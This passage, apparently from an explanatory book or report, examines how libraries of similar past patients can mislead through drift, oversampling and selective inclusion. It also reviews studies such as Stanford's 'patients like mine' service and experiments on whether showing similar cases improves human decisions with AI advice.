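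Treatment also changes over time, so a library that accurately records past cases can be wrong about present ones. Lengerich and colleagues compared three sets of intensive-care records that together span three decades at one hospital. In the oldest set, the risk of death rose sharply with the level of urea in the blood, while in the newest the effect was small. Sudden jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had also smoothed out. But the pattern for creatinine, another sign of kidney trouble, had become less intuitive. In the newest records, risk was highest at moderately raised levels and fell at very high ones, where doctors used continuous dialysis more often.

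The hospital can look for such changes by splitting the count by date. If it opened a follow-up clinic two years ago, it might find that nine of the ten earlier neighbours returned, compared with five of the ten since. The recent 50% is more relevant, but with only ten patients its interval runs from 24% to 76%.

### Correcting for deliberate oversampling

Designers sometimes skew a library on purpose. If few patients return, a model may have too few examples of returns to learn from, so the hospital might keep the records of every patient who returned and only some of the others. Elkan (2001) proved a theorem in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* on how to change the proportion of negative examples in training data when some mistakes are more serious than others. But changing that proportion also changes the share of a new patient's neighbours who returned.

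Suppose half the patients in the library returned, although the true rate is 15%. The correction uses *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

corrected odds = s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b) ÷ m/(1 − m)

Here s is the neighbour share, b is the true base rate and m is the proportion of the library that had the outcome. With a neighbour share of 70%, the calculation is:

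0.70/0.30 × 0.15/0.85 ÷ 0.50/0.50 = 0.41

Dividing odds by 1 plus the odds turns them back into a probability, so the corrected share is 0.41/1.41, or about 29%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 10,000 past patients, 1,500 returned and 8,500 did not. The library holds all 1,500 who returned but only 1,500 of the others, so each patient in it who did not return represents about 5.7 past patients. The six neighbours who did not return therefore represent 34 patients. Adding the 14 who returned makes 48, and 14 out of 48 is 29%.

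The uncertainty interval for 14 of 20 needs the same correction, which changes it from 48–85% to 14–51%. The hospital's base rate of 15% lies just inside the corrected interval, so the twenty neighbours no longer clearly show that this patient is at higher risk than average.

The formula assumes that a patient's chance of being in the library depended only on the outcome. In symbols, where x stands for the patient's features and y for the outcome:

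P(in library | x, y) = P(in library | y)

Suppose instead that the hospital kept records for half of the heart-failure patients who stayed at home, because a research team needed them, but for far fewer of the other patients who stayed at home. For a patient with heart failure, each of the six neighbours who stayed at home stands for only two people, so the corrected share is 14 out of 26, or 54%. The standard formula would still give 29%. The formula also requires the right base rate. If 20% of patients really return, it should give 37% instead of 29%.

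The hospital can avoid these problems by training its model on the altered data and counting neighbours in the full records. If it no longer has the full records, it needs to know how it chose which patients to keep.

### A library built from a model's mistakes

Some libraries are so selective that no correction can recover the true frequencies, though they work well for another purpose. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) asked a language model, Qwen3-32B, to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They built a library of about 400 past patients whose outcomes the model had predicted wrongly. For each new patient, the system looks for a similar case of the same sex and race and of similar age, and adds the closest match and its actual outcome to the prompt. About 30%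 of the time, no case was similar enough, so none was added.

This raised the predictions' AUROC from 0.806 to 0.873. XGBoost, trained on the same patients, scored 0.866 and gave more accurate probabilities. Without cases, instructions to be fair or to reason step by step did not raise AUROC, so the cases probably account for most of the gain. But Zhang and colleagues did not test a prompt with ordinary similar cases, so we can't tell whether choosing past mistakes as the cases helped.

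They also measured fairness, by comparing how often the model failed to predict a death in different groups.

| Groups compared | Deaths missed, basic prompt | Deaths missed, with cases | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 30.6% / 22.3% | 25.9% / 25.6% | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Age 18–59 / 60 and over | 14.3% / 32.3% | 17.0% / 29.6% | 18.0 | 12.6 |
| White / Black | 25.1% / 19.3% | 25.3% / 24.8% | 5.8 | 0.5 |
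| White / other | 25.1% / 33.6% | 25.3% / 27.5% | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| White / Asian | 25.1% / 24.3% | 25.3% / 22.2% | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The gap between men and women in the share of deaths missed almost disappeared, partly because the model missed more deaths among women than before. The gap between White and Black patients also almost disappeared, but only because the model missed more deaths among Black patients. The age gap remained large. The gap between White and Asian patients widened, but the test included only 154 Asian patients. About 22 of them would have died at the average rate, so one death could account for the change. The paper also reports that the system caught 85% of deaths overall, which doesn't fit with missing about 26% among both men and women.

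A doctor should not count outcomes in this library, because deaths are overrepresented. For every patient who died after the model predicted survival, it holds about two who survived after the model predicted death. About a third of its patients therefore died, compared with 14.4% of the patients in the study. The odds formula can't correct this, because whether a patient was included depended on the model's prediction as well as on the outcome.

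Suppose 100 past patients closely resemble a new one, the model predicted death for all of them, and 60 died. If the library holds only the model's mistakes, it can include only the 40 survivors. A search would then show a death rate of 0% among similar patients, when the true rate is 60%, and the formula would leave the 0% unchanged. One of those survivors may still be a useful warning if the model predicts death too readily.

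People who want a particular answer can skew a library less openly through the cases they exclude. Suppose a manager who hopes to shorten hospital stays starts with 1,000 past patients, 280 of whom returned, and leaves out 100 as "too complex to compare". If 80 of those 100 returned, the rate falls from 28% to 22%. The exclusion sounds reasonable, and nobody looking at the final list would notice it. The hospital should set its exclusion rules before anyone sees the outcomes, and report how many patients each rule removed and how many of them returned. Comparing the library's overall return rate with the hospital's also helps, but the two can match even if the library has too few returning heart patients and too many returning surgical ones.

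### Stanford's "patients like mine" service

Experts can prevent many of these problems by building a new group of past patients for each question. A service at Stanford's medical centre that grew out of a single case has done this. *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era* (Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland, 2011) describes the case, a 13-year-old girl with lupus whose kidneys were leaking protein and whose pancreas was inflamed. She was at risk of blood clots, but drugs that prevent clots can cause bleeding, and she needed procedures such as a kidney biopsy. Her doctors found no relevant studies. According to Stanford's own account (Digitale, 2011), colleagues thought the drugs were probably unnecessary but had little evidence for that view.

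Frankovich searched the records of 98 children with lupus the hospital had treated in the previous few years. Ten had developed clots, including 7 of the 23 with a long-lasting, heavy loss of protein and 5 of the 8 with an inflamed pancreas. The search took less than four hours, and the girl received the drug within a day of admission. She had no clot and no complications from the drug. Frankovich and colleagues admit that "we may never really know" whether the decision was right.

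The counts were a reasonable basis for worry, even though the confidence interval for 5 of 8 is wide, from 31% to 86%. But the published table shows only how often these children developed clots, and the decision also depended on how often the drug caused bleeding in children like them.

In 2017, Stanford launched a pilot consultation service based on the idea. *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, 2019) argues against letting software answer such questions by itself. In the Stanford service, a doctor with training in informatics discusses the question with the doctor who asked it. A data specialist then turns it into exact criteria and searches the records, a data scientist analyses the results, and the team explains them in a report. The specialist can look through individual anonymised records to check that the criteria have found the right people.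 The same kind of check exposed the errors in the New York pneumonia data. Clinicians can also inspect the definition of the group, as in Zheng's cohort proposal.

One doctor asked whether patients with slightly raised levels of free light chains, proteins that doctors measure when they suspect certain blood cancers, went on to develop cancer. The team defined "slightly raised" by exact ranges, excluded anyone with a history of blood cancer, and required a normal ratio between the two types of light chain. It found 760 patients with raised levels and 1,012 with normal ones. Those with raised levels were significantly more likely to develop a blood cancer over time (p < 0.001). Gombar and colleagues don't report how much more likely, which the doctor would need to know to advise a patient.

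The difference remained after *matching*, which compares patients with similar recorded features. The service often matches on a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a patient with a given record would receive the treatment. The invented numbers below show why matching matters when doctors treat sicker patients differently.

| | Returned, with home visits | Returned, without visits |
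|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 36 of 80 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 37 of 100 (37%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Across all patients, home visits seem to make a return more likely, but among equally ill patients they seem to help. The visits look harmful overall because most went to severely ill patients, a problem called *confounding*. Matching on severity removes this confounding, but only if the hospital has recorded severity. Gombar and colleagues state that their matching controls for observable characteristics, such as age, sex, diagnoses and treatments. In the light-chain example, doctors may also have tested patients with raised levels more often afterwards, and so found cancers they would have missed in other patients.

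### What the evaluation measured

The pilot handled 150 consultations, according to Shah's slides *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, which share their title with the article. *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service*, by Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, evaluated the first 100 requests, which came from 53 users. The team completed 83 of them, in a median of five days. It could not complete the others for reasons such as missing data or too few matching patients. The estimated cost was about $550 per consultation, assuming a team costing $575,000 a year handles 20 a week.

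Ten consultations changed patient care, meaning that the doctor planned to treat a current or future patient differently. Fifty-two guided further research, and 27 led to no clear action. One of the ten concerned a child with a rare nerve disorder. The team summarised the diagnoses and treatments of 118 patients of similar age, and the child improved after a trial of steroids. Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody measured whether patients in general did better because of the service. They also note that the doctors chose to use it and so may have been inclined to find it valuable.

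To test their methods, Callahan and colleagues took pairs of drugs and outcomes that other researchers had listed as unrelated, and checked how often their analysis found a link anyway. It found one for 27 of 137 pairs (20%) from one list and 7 of 42 (17%) from another. At the significance level they used, chance alone should produce about 5%. Much of the excess is probably due to confounding that matching failed to remove, along with errors in the records. The code had correctly removed confounding in artificial data, but the records there included the only confounding feature.

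Callahan and colleagues also repeated some treatment comparisons using insurance claims from other patients. The conclusions agreed for 40 of 59 outcomes in one database and 39 of 53 in another. They point out that randomised trials agree with each other about as often. But agreement between databases can't rule out confounding, because doctors everywhere may give the stronger drug to sicker patients.

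Lai, Chang and colleagues (2021), a British team, tried to deal with this by adding a different kind of evidence. In *An informatics consult approach for generating clinical evidence for treatment decisions*, they examined whether people with both an irregular heartbeat and liver cirrhosis should take warfarin, which prevents clots but can cause bleeding. They found no trials in such patients. They identified 1,022 eligible patients in the records of 3.9 million adults, and matched 235 who had started warfarin with 526 who had not. Those on warfarin died at a 39% lower rate (95% interval 24% to 51%). Some of that difference may be because doctors avoid starting warfarin in patients who already seem close to death.

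Lai and colleagues therefore looked at genes that affect levels of vitamin K1, whose action warfarin blocks. Doctors' choices about whom to treat don't affect people's genes, so this evidence avoids that source of bias. Higher predicted vitamin K1 levels were associated with slightly more strokes, as expected if warfarin helps, but three other ways of analysing the same data did not confirm the result for strokes overall. The genetic data also came from the general population, not from people with cirrhosis.

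Small numbers are still a problem when the comparison is automated. *Deriving Treatment Decision Support From Dutch Electronic Health Records* (Pinho, Meijer and de Graaf, 2024) used a trained similarity model to find past patients like a given person with type 2 diabetes, then compared the results of different treatments. The procedure worked technically, but even with records from 11,490 patients, the groups were generally too small to show that one treatment was better. The records also lacked doses, so a patient whose doctor had doubled the dose of a drug was counted as having no change in treatment.

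## Do people decide better when they are shown similar cases?

Seeing similar cases sometimes helps people decide better, but few experiments test this directly by comparing people who see a prediction with similar cases to people who see the prediction alone. Whether the cases help depends on how the system picks them, what it shows about them and how often its predictions are wrong.

### Liking, trusting, deciding and rejecting

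After seeing the 20 similar patients, a doctor may like the explanation, trust the model more, make better decisions or get better at rejecting the model's mistakes. One of these can improve while another gets worse. Suppose the model's advice is right for 80 of 100 patients. A doctor who follows all of it gets 80 patients right and catches none of the 20 mistakes. A doctor who rejects 10 of the mistakes, but also rejects correct advice for 15 patients, gets 75 right.

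*Overreliance* means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. It separates trust, an attitude that researchers often measure with questionnaires, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. People can also agree with advice without relying on it. For example, a doctor who had already decided that a patient would return isn't relying on a model that predicts the same. Many experiments therefore record people's answers before and after they see the advice.

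In Ford and Keane's study of handwritten Kannada digits, people who saw typical examples judged the model's answers correctly 70% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw ordinary nearest neighbours. They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. Yet the two groups found the examples about equally helpful, and their trust and satisfaction did not differ detectably, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the benefit. Both groups also rated the examples as less helpful when the model was wrong (about 3.2 out of 5) than when it was right (about 4.4), although they most needed help when it was wrong.

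### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 26 people, most of whom knew machine learning well. Half judged from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed people's professions from short biographies. Everyone answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with a model's predictions while thinking aloud. For eight questions, the screen also showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two nearest neighbours from the training data, with the true outcome and the model's prediction for each.

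The researchers chose questions on which the model was right 62.5% of the time. Participants working alone got 61% of the income questions and 60% of the biographies right. With neighbours, they got 71% right on both tasks, which was better than both their own earlier scores and the model's. With feature explanations, they got 61% of the incomes and 64% of the biographies right. The improvement with neighbours was statistically significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07), and Chen and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. Copying the nearest neighbour's outcome would have given participants only 63% on incomes and 60% on biographies, so they were doing more than that.

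*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from 274 people, mostly psychology students and paid online workers. Participants named the species of bird in each of 12 photographs, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12. One group saw only the AI's suggestions. Other groups also saw highlighting on the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI, the two nearest training photographs, or those two photographs with highlighting.

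Accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points in the group that saw only the AI's suggestions and by 7.3 points in the group that also saw neighbours, so the neighbours brought no overall benefit. They seemed to change how people used the advice, though. When people had the right answer and the AI suggested a wrong one, those who saw only suggestions kept their answer 89% of the time, compared with 79% for those who also saw neighbours. The drop was statistically significant when the two groups with neighbours were combined, but its 95% interval ran from 1 to 25 points. People who saw neighbours also switched more often from a wrong answer to a correct suggestion, but the evidence for a difference from suggestions alone was not clear.

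| | Chen and colleagues | Casolin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26, mostly familiar with machine learning | 274, mostly students and online workers |
| Task | Income or profession | Bird species |
| AI accuracy on the cases used | 62.5% | 58% |
| What the neighbours showed | Features or text, true outcome, AI's prediction | Photograph only |
| Accuracy alone, then with neighbours | 61% to 71%; 60% to 71% | 58% to 65% |
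| Accuracy alone, then with advice only | Not tested | 60% to 67% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 63% | 79% (89% with advice only) |
| Left a wrong answer for right advice | 62% | 49% (41% with advice only) |

The last two figures for Chen and colleagues come from adding up the counts in their results for both tasks. These figures are only roughly comparable with those in the other column, because Casolin and colleagues averaged across participants and asked for the first answer just before giving the advice.

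The findings conflict less than they seem to. In the bird experiment, every group, including the one shown no explanations, was more accurate on average with the AI's help than without it, and more accurate than the AI. Chen's participants might therefore have improved with bare predictions too. The counts make this more likely, because all of the participants' improvement came from questions the model got right. On those, their correct answers rose from 88 out of 130 alone to 114 with neighbours. On the questions the model got wrong, their correct answers fell from 38 out of 78 to 34.

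Chen's experiment gives better evidence that neighbours are preferable to feature explanations. When the model was right, participants gave 114 correct answers out of 130 with each kind of explanation. When it was wrong, they gave 34 out of 78 with neighbours and 16 out of 78 with feature explanations. Less than half of this gap existed before they saw any advice, when they had answered 38 of the neighbour questions and 31 of the feature questions correctly. Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. Eleven preferred feature explanations and ten preferred neighbours, but seven of those eleven had done better with neighbours.

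### What people could see about the neighbours

The most likely reason for the different results is that Chen's participants could see when the model had been wrong about similar cases. In 23 of the 78 decisions where the model was wrong, it had also misclassified both neighbours, and participants answered 20 of those 23 correctly. In the other 55, they answered only 14 correctly. The model never misclassified both neighbours when its current prediction was right, so two past mistakes were a strong reason to reject its advice. Seeing the model's past mistakes also helped participants notice their own errors. With neighbours, they corrected 10 of the 40 answers that both they and the model had got wrong, compared with 3 of 47 with feature explanations.

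People in the bird experiment got no such warning. Casolin and colleagues left out the labels so that the neighbours would give about the same information as the highlighting. For 10 of the 12 photographs, including four of the five for which the AI's suggestion was wrong, both neighbours belonged to the species the AI had suggested. A wrong suggestion therefore usually came with two photographs of the wrong species that were, by the network's measure, similar to the bird being identified.

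The searches differed too. Casolin and colleagues compared the network's internal activity, so the neighbours tended to reflect the network's own errors. Chen and colleagues used ordinary distance between the recorded features or word counts. The search based on internal activity was worse at exposing the model's mistakes, which is consistent with the trade-off between faithfulness and independence.

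Other differences may have mattered. Thinking aloud could have made Chen's participants study the neighbours more carefully, and people who know machine learning are more likely to understand what a misclassified training case implies. Photographs are also easier to compare at a glance than census records. To separate these explanations, researchers could show one group the neighbours with labels, another the same neighbours without labels and a third the prediction alone.

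An earlier study by Wang and Yin found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature explanations did. Chen and colleagues point out that the study used only examples the model had classified correctly, so the examples could not warn people that a prediction might be wrong. This fits the idea that examples help by showing the model's past mistakes. It is also a reason to add to the readmission screen that the model was right about 16 of the 20 most similar patients, provided that this number tends to be lower when the model's predictions are poor.

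### When all the neighbours support the prediction

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested what happens when people see only supporting cases. They asked 709 online participants to decide whether an AI's labels for photographs were right. About half of the participants judged bird species and the rest judged everyday objects. By design, half of the labels were wrong.

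One group saw only the label and the AI's confidence. Another also saw up to five nearest neighbours, all from the predicted class. For this group, the confidence figure was the proportion of the 20 nearest images that belonged to that class. This display was close to the hospital's, with a proportion out of 20 neighbours and a few matching cases. Other groups saw neighbours with boxes linking up to five parts of the photograph to the matching parts of each neighbour, such as one bird's head to another's. The table gives the results for birds, using the better of two versions of the boxes.

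| What people saw | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours as well | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours with matched parts | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

Plain neighbours made people more likely to accept a label, whether it was right or wrong. We would expect this when a system shows only cases that agree with its prediction. Matched parts made people more sceptical, perhaps because a box around a patch of background shows that the match is poor. The boxes seem to have helped, because people who saw the same kind of neighbours without them were right only 65.7% of the time.

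On everyday objects, people did best with no explanation. They were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% when shown plain neighbours and at most 78.9% when shown matched parts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that explanations hinder people who already know the objects. However, each group judged a different model's answers, so some groups may have seen mistakes that were easier to spot.

The ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that people accepted correct bird labels and rejected wrong ones at the same rates, but that 85% of the labels were correct instead of 50%. People with no explanation would then be right 82.6% of the time, those with matched parts 81.1% and those with plain neighbours 86.8%. Plain neighbours would lead to the best decisions, even though people shown them were the worst at catching mistakes, because there would be few mistakes to catch.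 People with matched parts would do better than those with no explanation only if the AI were right less than about 76% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because people might become more trusting if they noticed that the AI was usually right. But scepticism helps people much more in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong than it would with a more accurate AI.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the results would be if the AI labelled the images it was confident about and people judged the rest. On everyday objects, this was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, but the gain was as large when people saw no explanation as when they saw matched parts. On birds, the average gain across the four systems was 0.02 percentage points.

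### When a neighbour makes a mistake look reasonable

A neighbour can also change how people see an error they have noticed. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with handwritten digits and error rates from 3% to 60%. Examples changed how correct people thought the system's mistakes were.

In a follow-up, *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) asked 163 people to rate labels for photographs, 24 of which a network had misclassified. Each photograph came with its nearest neighbour. For half of the misclassified photographs, boxes also marked the part that had most influenced the network and the matching part of the neighbour. In one example, the network had labelled a pie decorated with lemons as a lemon. The neighbour was a photograph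 of a lemon, with a box around the pulp.

For four ambiguous photographs like this one, people rated the wrong label as slightly more correct when they saw the boxes (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 without them). Kenny and colleagues consider this judgment better calibrated, since the label "lemon" is partly defensible. That is reasonable for a pie with lemons on it, but the same effect would be harmful if it led a doctor to find a wrong diagnosis defensible. The evidence is also weak. The researchers chose the ambiguous photographs after seeing the ratings, found the effect in only one of two sets of images and used a one-sided test (p = 0.036). Everyone saw a neighbour, so the experiment didn't isolate the neighbour's effect.

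Neither Ford and Keane's study nor the experiment in *Comparables XAI* establishes whether a hospital should show similar patients at all.

### Do experts do any better?

There is little evidence on whether doctors' expertise helps them see through a misleading match. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. In the same review, seven studies reported that explanations and other aids improved reliance, five reported that they worsened it, and six reported no clear effect.

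Casolin and colleagues describe a bird-identification study by Morrison and colleagues in which experts were more likely than novices to be misled when the AI suggested the wrong species and the example photographs matched that suggestion. Experts may be better at seeing that two birds are alike, which would make a well-matched photograph of the wrong species more persuasive to them. The AI was far more accurate than many of the participants, so following its suggestions was usually sensible.

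The best-known medical comparison is *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), by Tschandl and colleagues. In their experiment, 302 people, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, diagnosed magnified images of skin growths. When the system displayed its probability for each of seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. When it displayed similar images with known diagnoses instead of the probabilities, their accuracy did not improve. Without the probabilities, participants had to work out for themselves what the images implied. The result is a good reason not to replace a prediction with similar cases, but it doesn't show whether adding similar cases to a prediction helps. Tschandl and colleagues also found that a faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level of experience.

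A later clinical study by Du and colleagues (2022) compared example-based explanations with feature-based ones and found no significant difference in how often people accepted the recommendations. But acceptance is a poor measure of success, because people can accept bad advice as well as good.

These results are also hard to apply to readmission, because advice about a bird's species is either right or wrong, but a forecast of risk can be judged only over many patients. A hospital therefore can't test its screen by counting how often doctors reject predictions that later fail. It could instead randomly assign doctors to see the model's risk with or without similar patients, ask each doctor for a probability, and compare the two groups' average Brier scores across many past patients. To measure overreliance, it could include some patients whose risk the model is known to overstate, such as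 those from the ward that used to send people home too early.

### Can AI models stand in for the participants?

Experiments with doctors are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to try them out on language models. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies, including Chen's. They told each model to pretend to be a participant and gave it 16 cases in each of 26 rounds. The model judged every case with no added information, with a prediction and a feature explanation, and with a prediction and two labelled neighbours.

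They then checked whether each model's average scores ranked the three conditions in the same order as the human scores. On the income task, people had scored highest with neighbours (71.1%), then working alone (61.1%), then with feature explanations (60.6%). Four of the 14 models reproduced this order exactly, and all 14 had a positive *rank correlation* with it. Rank correlation runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

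A positive correlation means little with only three conditions. Three of the six possible orders correlate with the human order at 0.5 or better, so a random order would do so half the time. Nine models scored exactly 0.5, which means they swapped two adjacent conditions. The score is the same whether a model swapped working alone with feature explanations, where the human difference was only half a percentage point, or swapped neighbours with working alone, which reverses the main result.

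The human order is also an uncertain standard, since only 13 people did the income task. The stand-in experiment repeated the human study's main weakness. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that the condition without an explanation also had no AI prediction, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing neighbours from the benefit of seeing the prediction. They left the biography task out of their main analysis because the models already did very well on it unaided, which left little room for advice to help.

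The stand-ins agreed best with people on a 2000 study of film recommendations, with an average correlation of 0.76. Herlocker and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to see a film, and an explanation based on the ratings of similar users got the highest average. These answers can't be right or wrong, so the study measured persuasion. A model that predicts which explanation people will find persuasive may not help predict which one will improve their decisions.

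Simulated participants can still be useful for a first check. Researchers can use them to find confusing explanations and questions that are too easy, and to compare many versions of a screen before any doctor sees one. Large differences are the safest to test this way, because across 26 comparisons from four of the studies, more models reproduced the human result when the difference between people's scores was larger.

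But asking one model the same question 100 times is different from asking 100 people, and Kenny and colleagues note that the model's answers may not vary as people's do. A model also lacks a doctor's time pressure and responsibility for patients, which both affect how much effort a doctor puts into checking advice. We need experiments with doctors to learn whether 14 matching cases would mislead a tired one, and Kenny and colleagues present their method as an addition to human studies.

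### Do explanations by similar cases seem fair?

A person who is refused a loan may care more about whether the explanation gives a fair reason than about whether it helps the bank. Binns and colleagues (2018) studied this in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* by describing automated decisions, such as those about loans and insurance, and explaining them in different ways. Their case-based explanation for car insurance was the one about Claire, the earlier customer who had an accident.

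The research included a laboratory study with 19 people and two online experiments. Among 325 people who each saw only one style of explanation, the style made no clear difference to how just the decision seemed. Among 65 people who saw several styles, the style did make a difference, and decisions tended to seem less just when the explanation was case-based. People may accept Claire's accident as a reason until they see another kind of explanation, such as how much less they would pay if they drove more slowly.

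Participants in the laboratory objected that automated decisions were arbitrary, affronted people's dignity and judged an individual by generalising from other people. These objections were not only about cases, but the last applies especially to Claire's story, because the accident was something she did or that happened to her, and the new customer has no way to answer for it.

Dodge and colleagues (2019) got a similar result when they asked 160 online participants to judge the fairness of their reoffending model. People tended to rate the case-based explanations as less fair than other kinds, probably because these explanations made the weakness of the evidence easy to see. Someone who learns that 6 of the 10 people identical to Iliana reoffended also learns that 4 did not, whereas a list of influential features does not show how often the prediction fails.

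In both studies, participants judged decisions about other people, so the results may not apply to someone who has just been refused a loan or denied bail. A low rating also doesn't show that an explanation is bad. If a court detains someone because 6 out of 10 similar people reoffended, an explanation that leads people to question the decision may serve the defendant better than one that reassures people.
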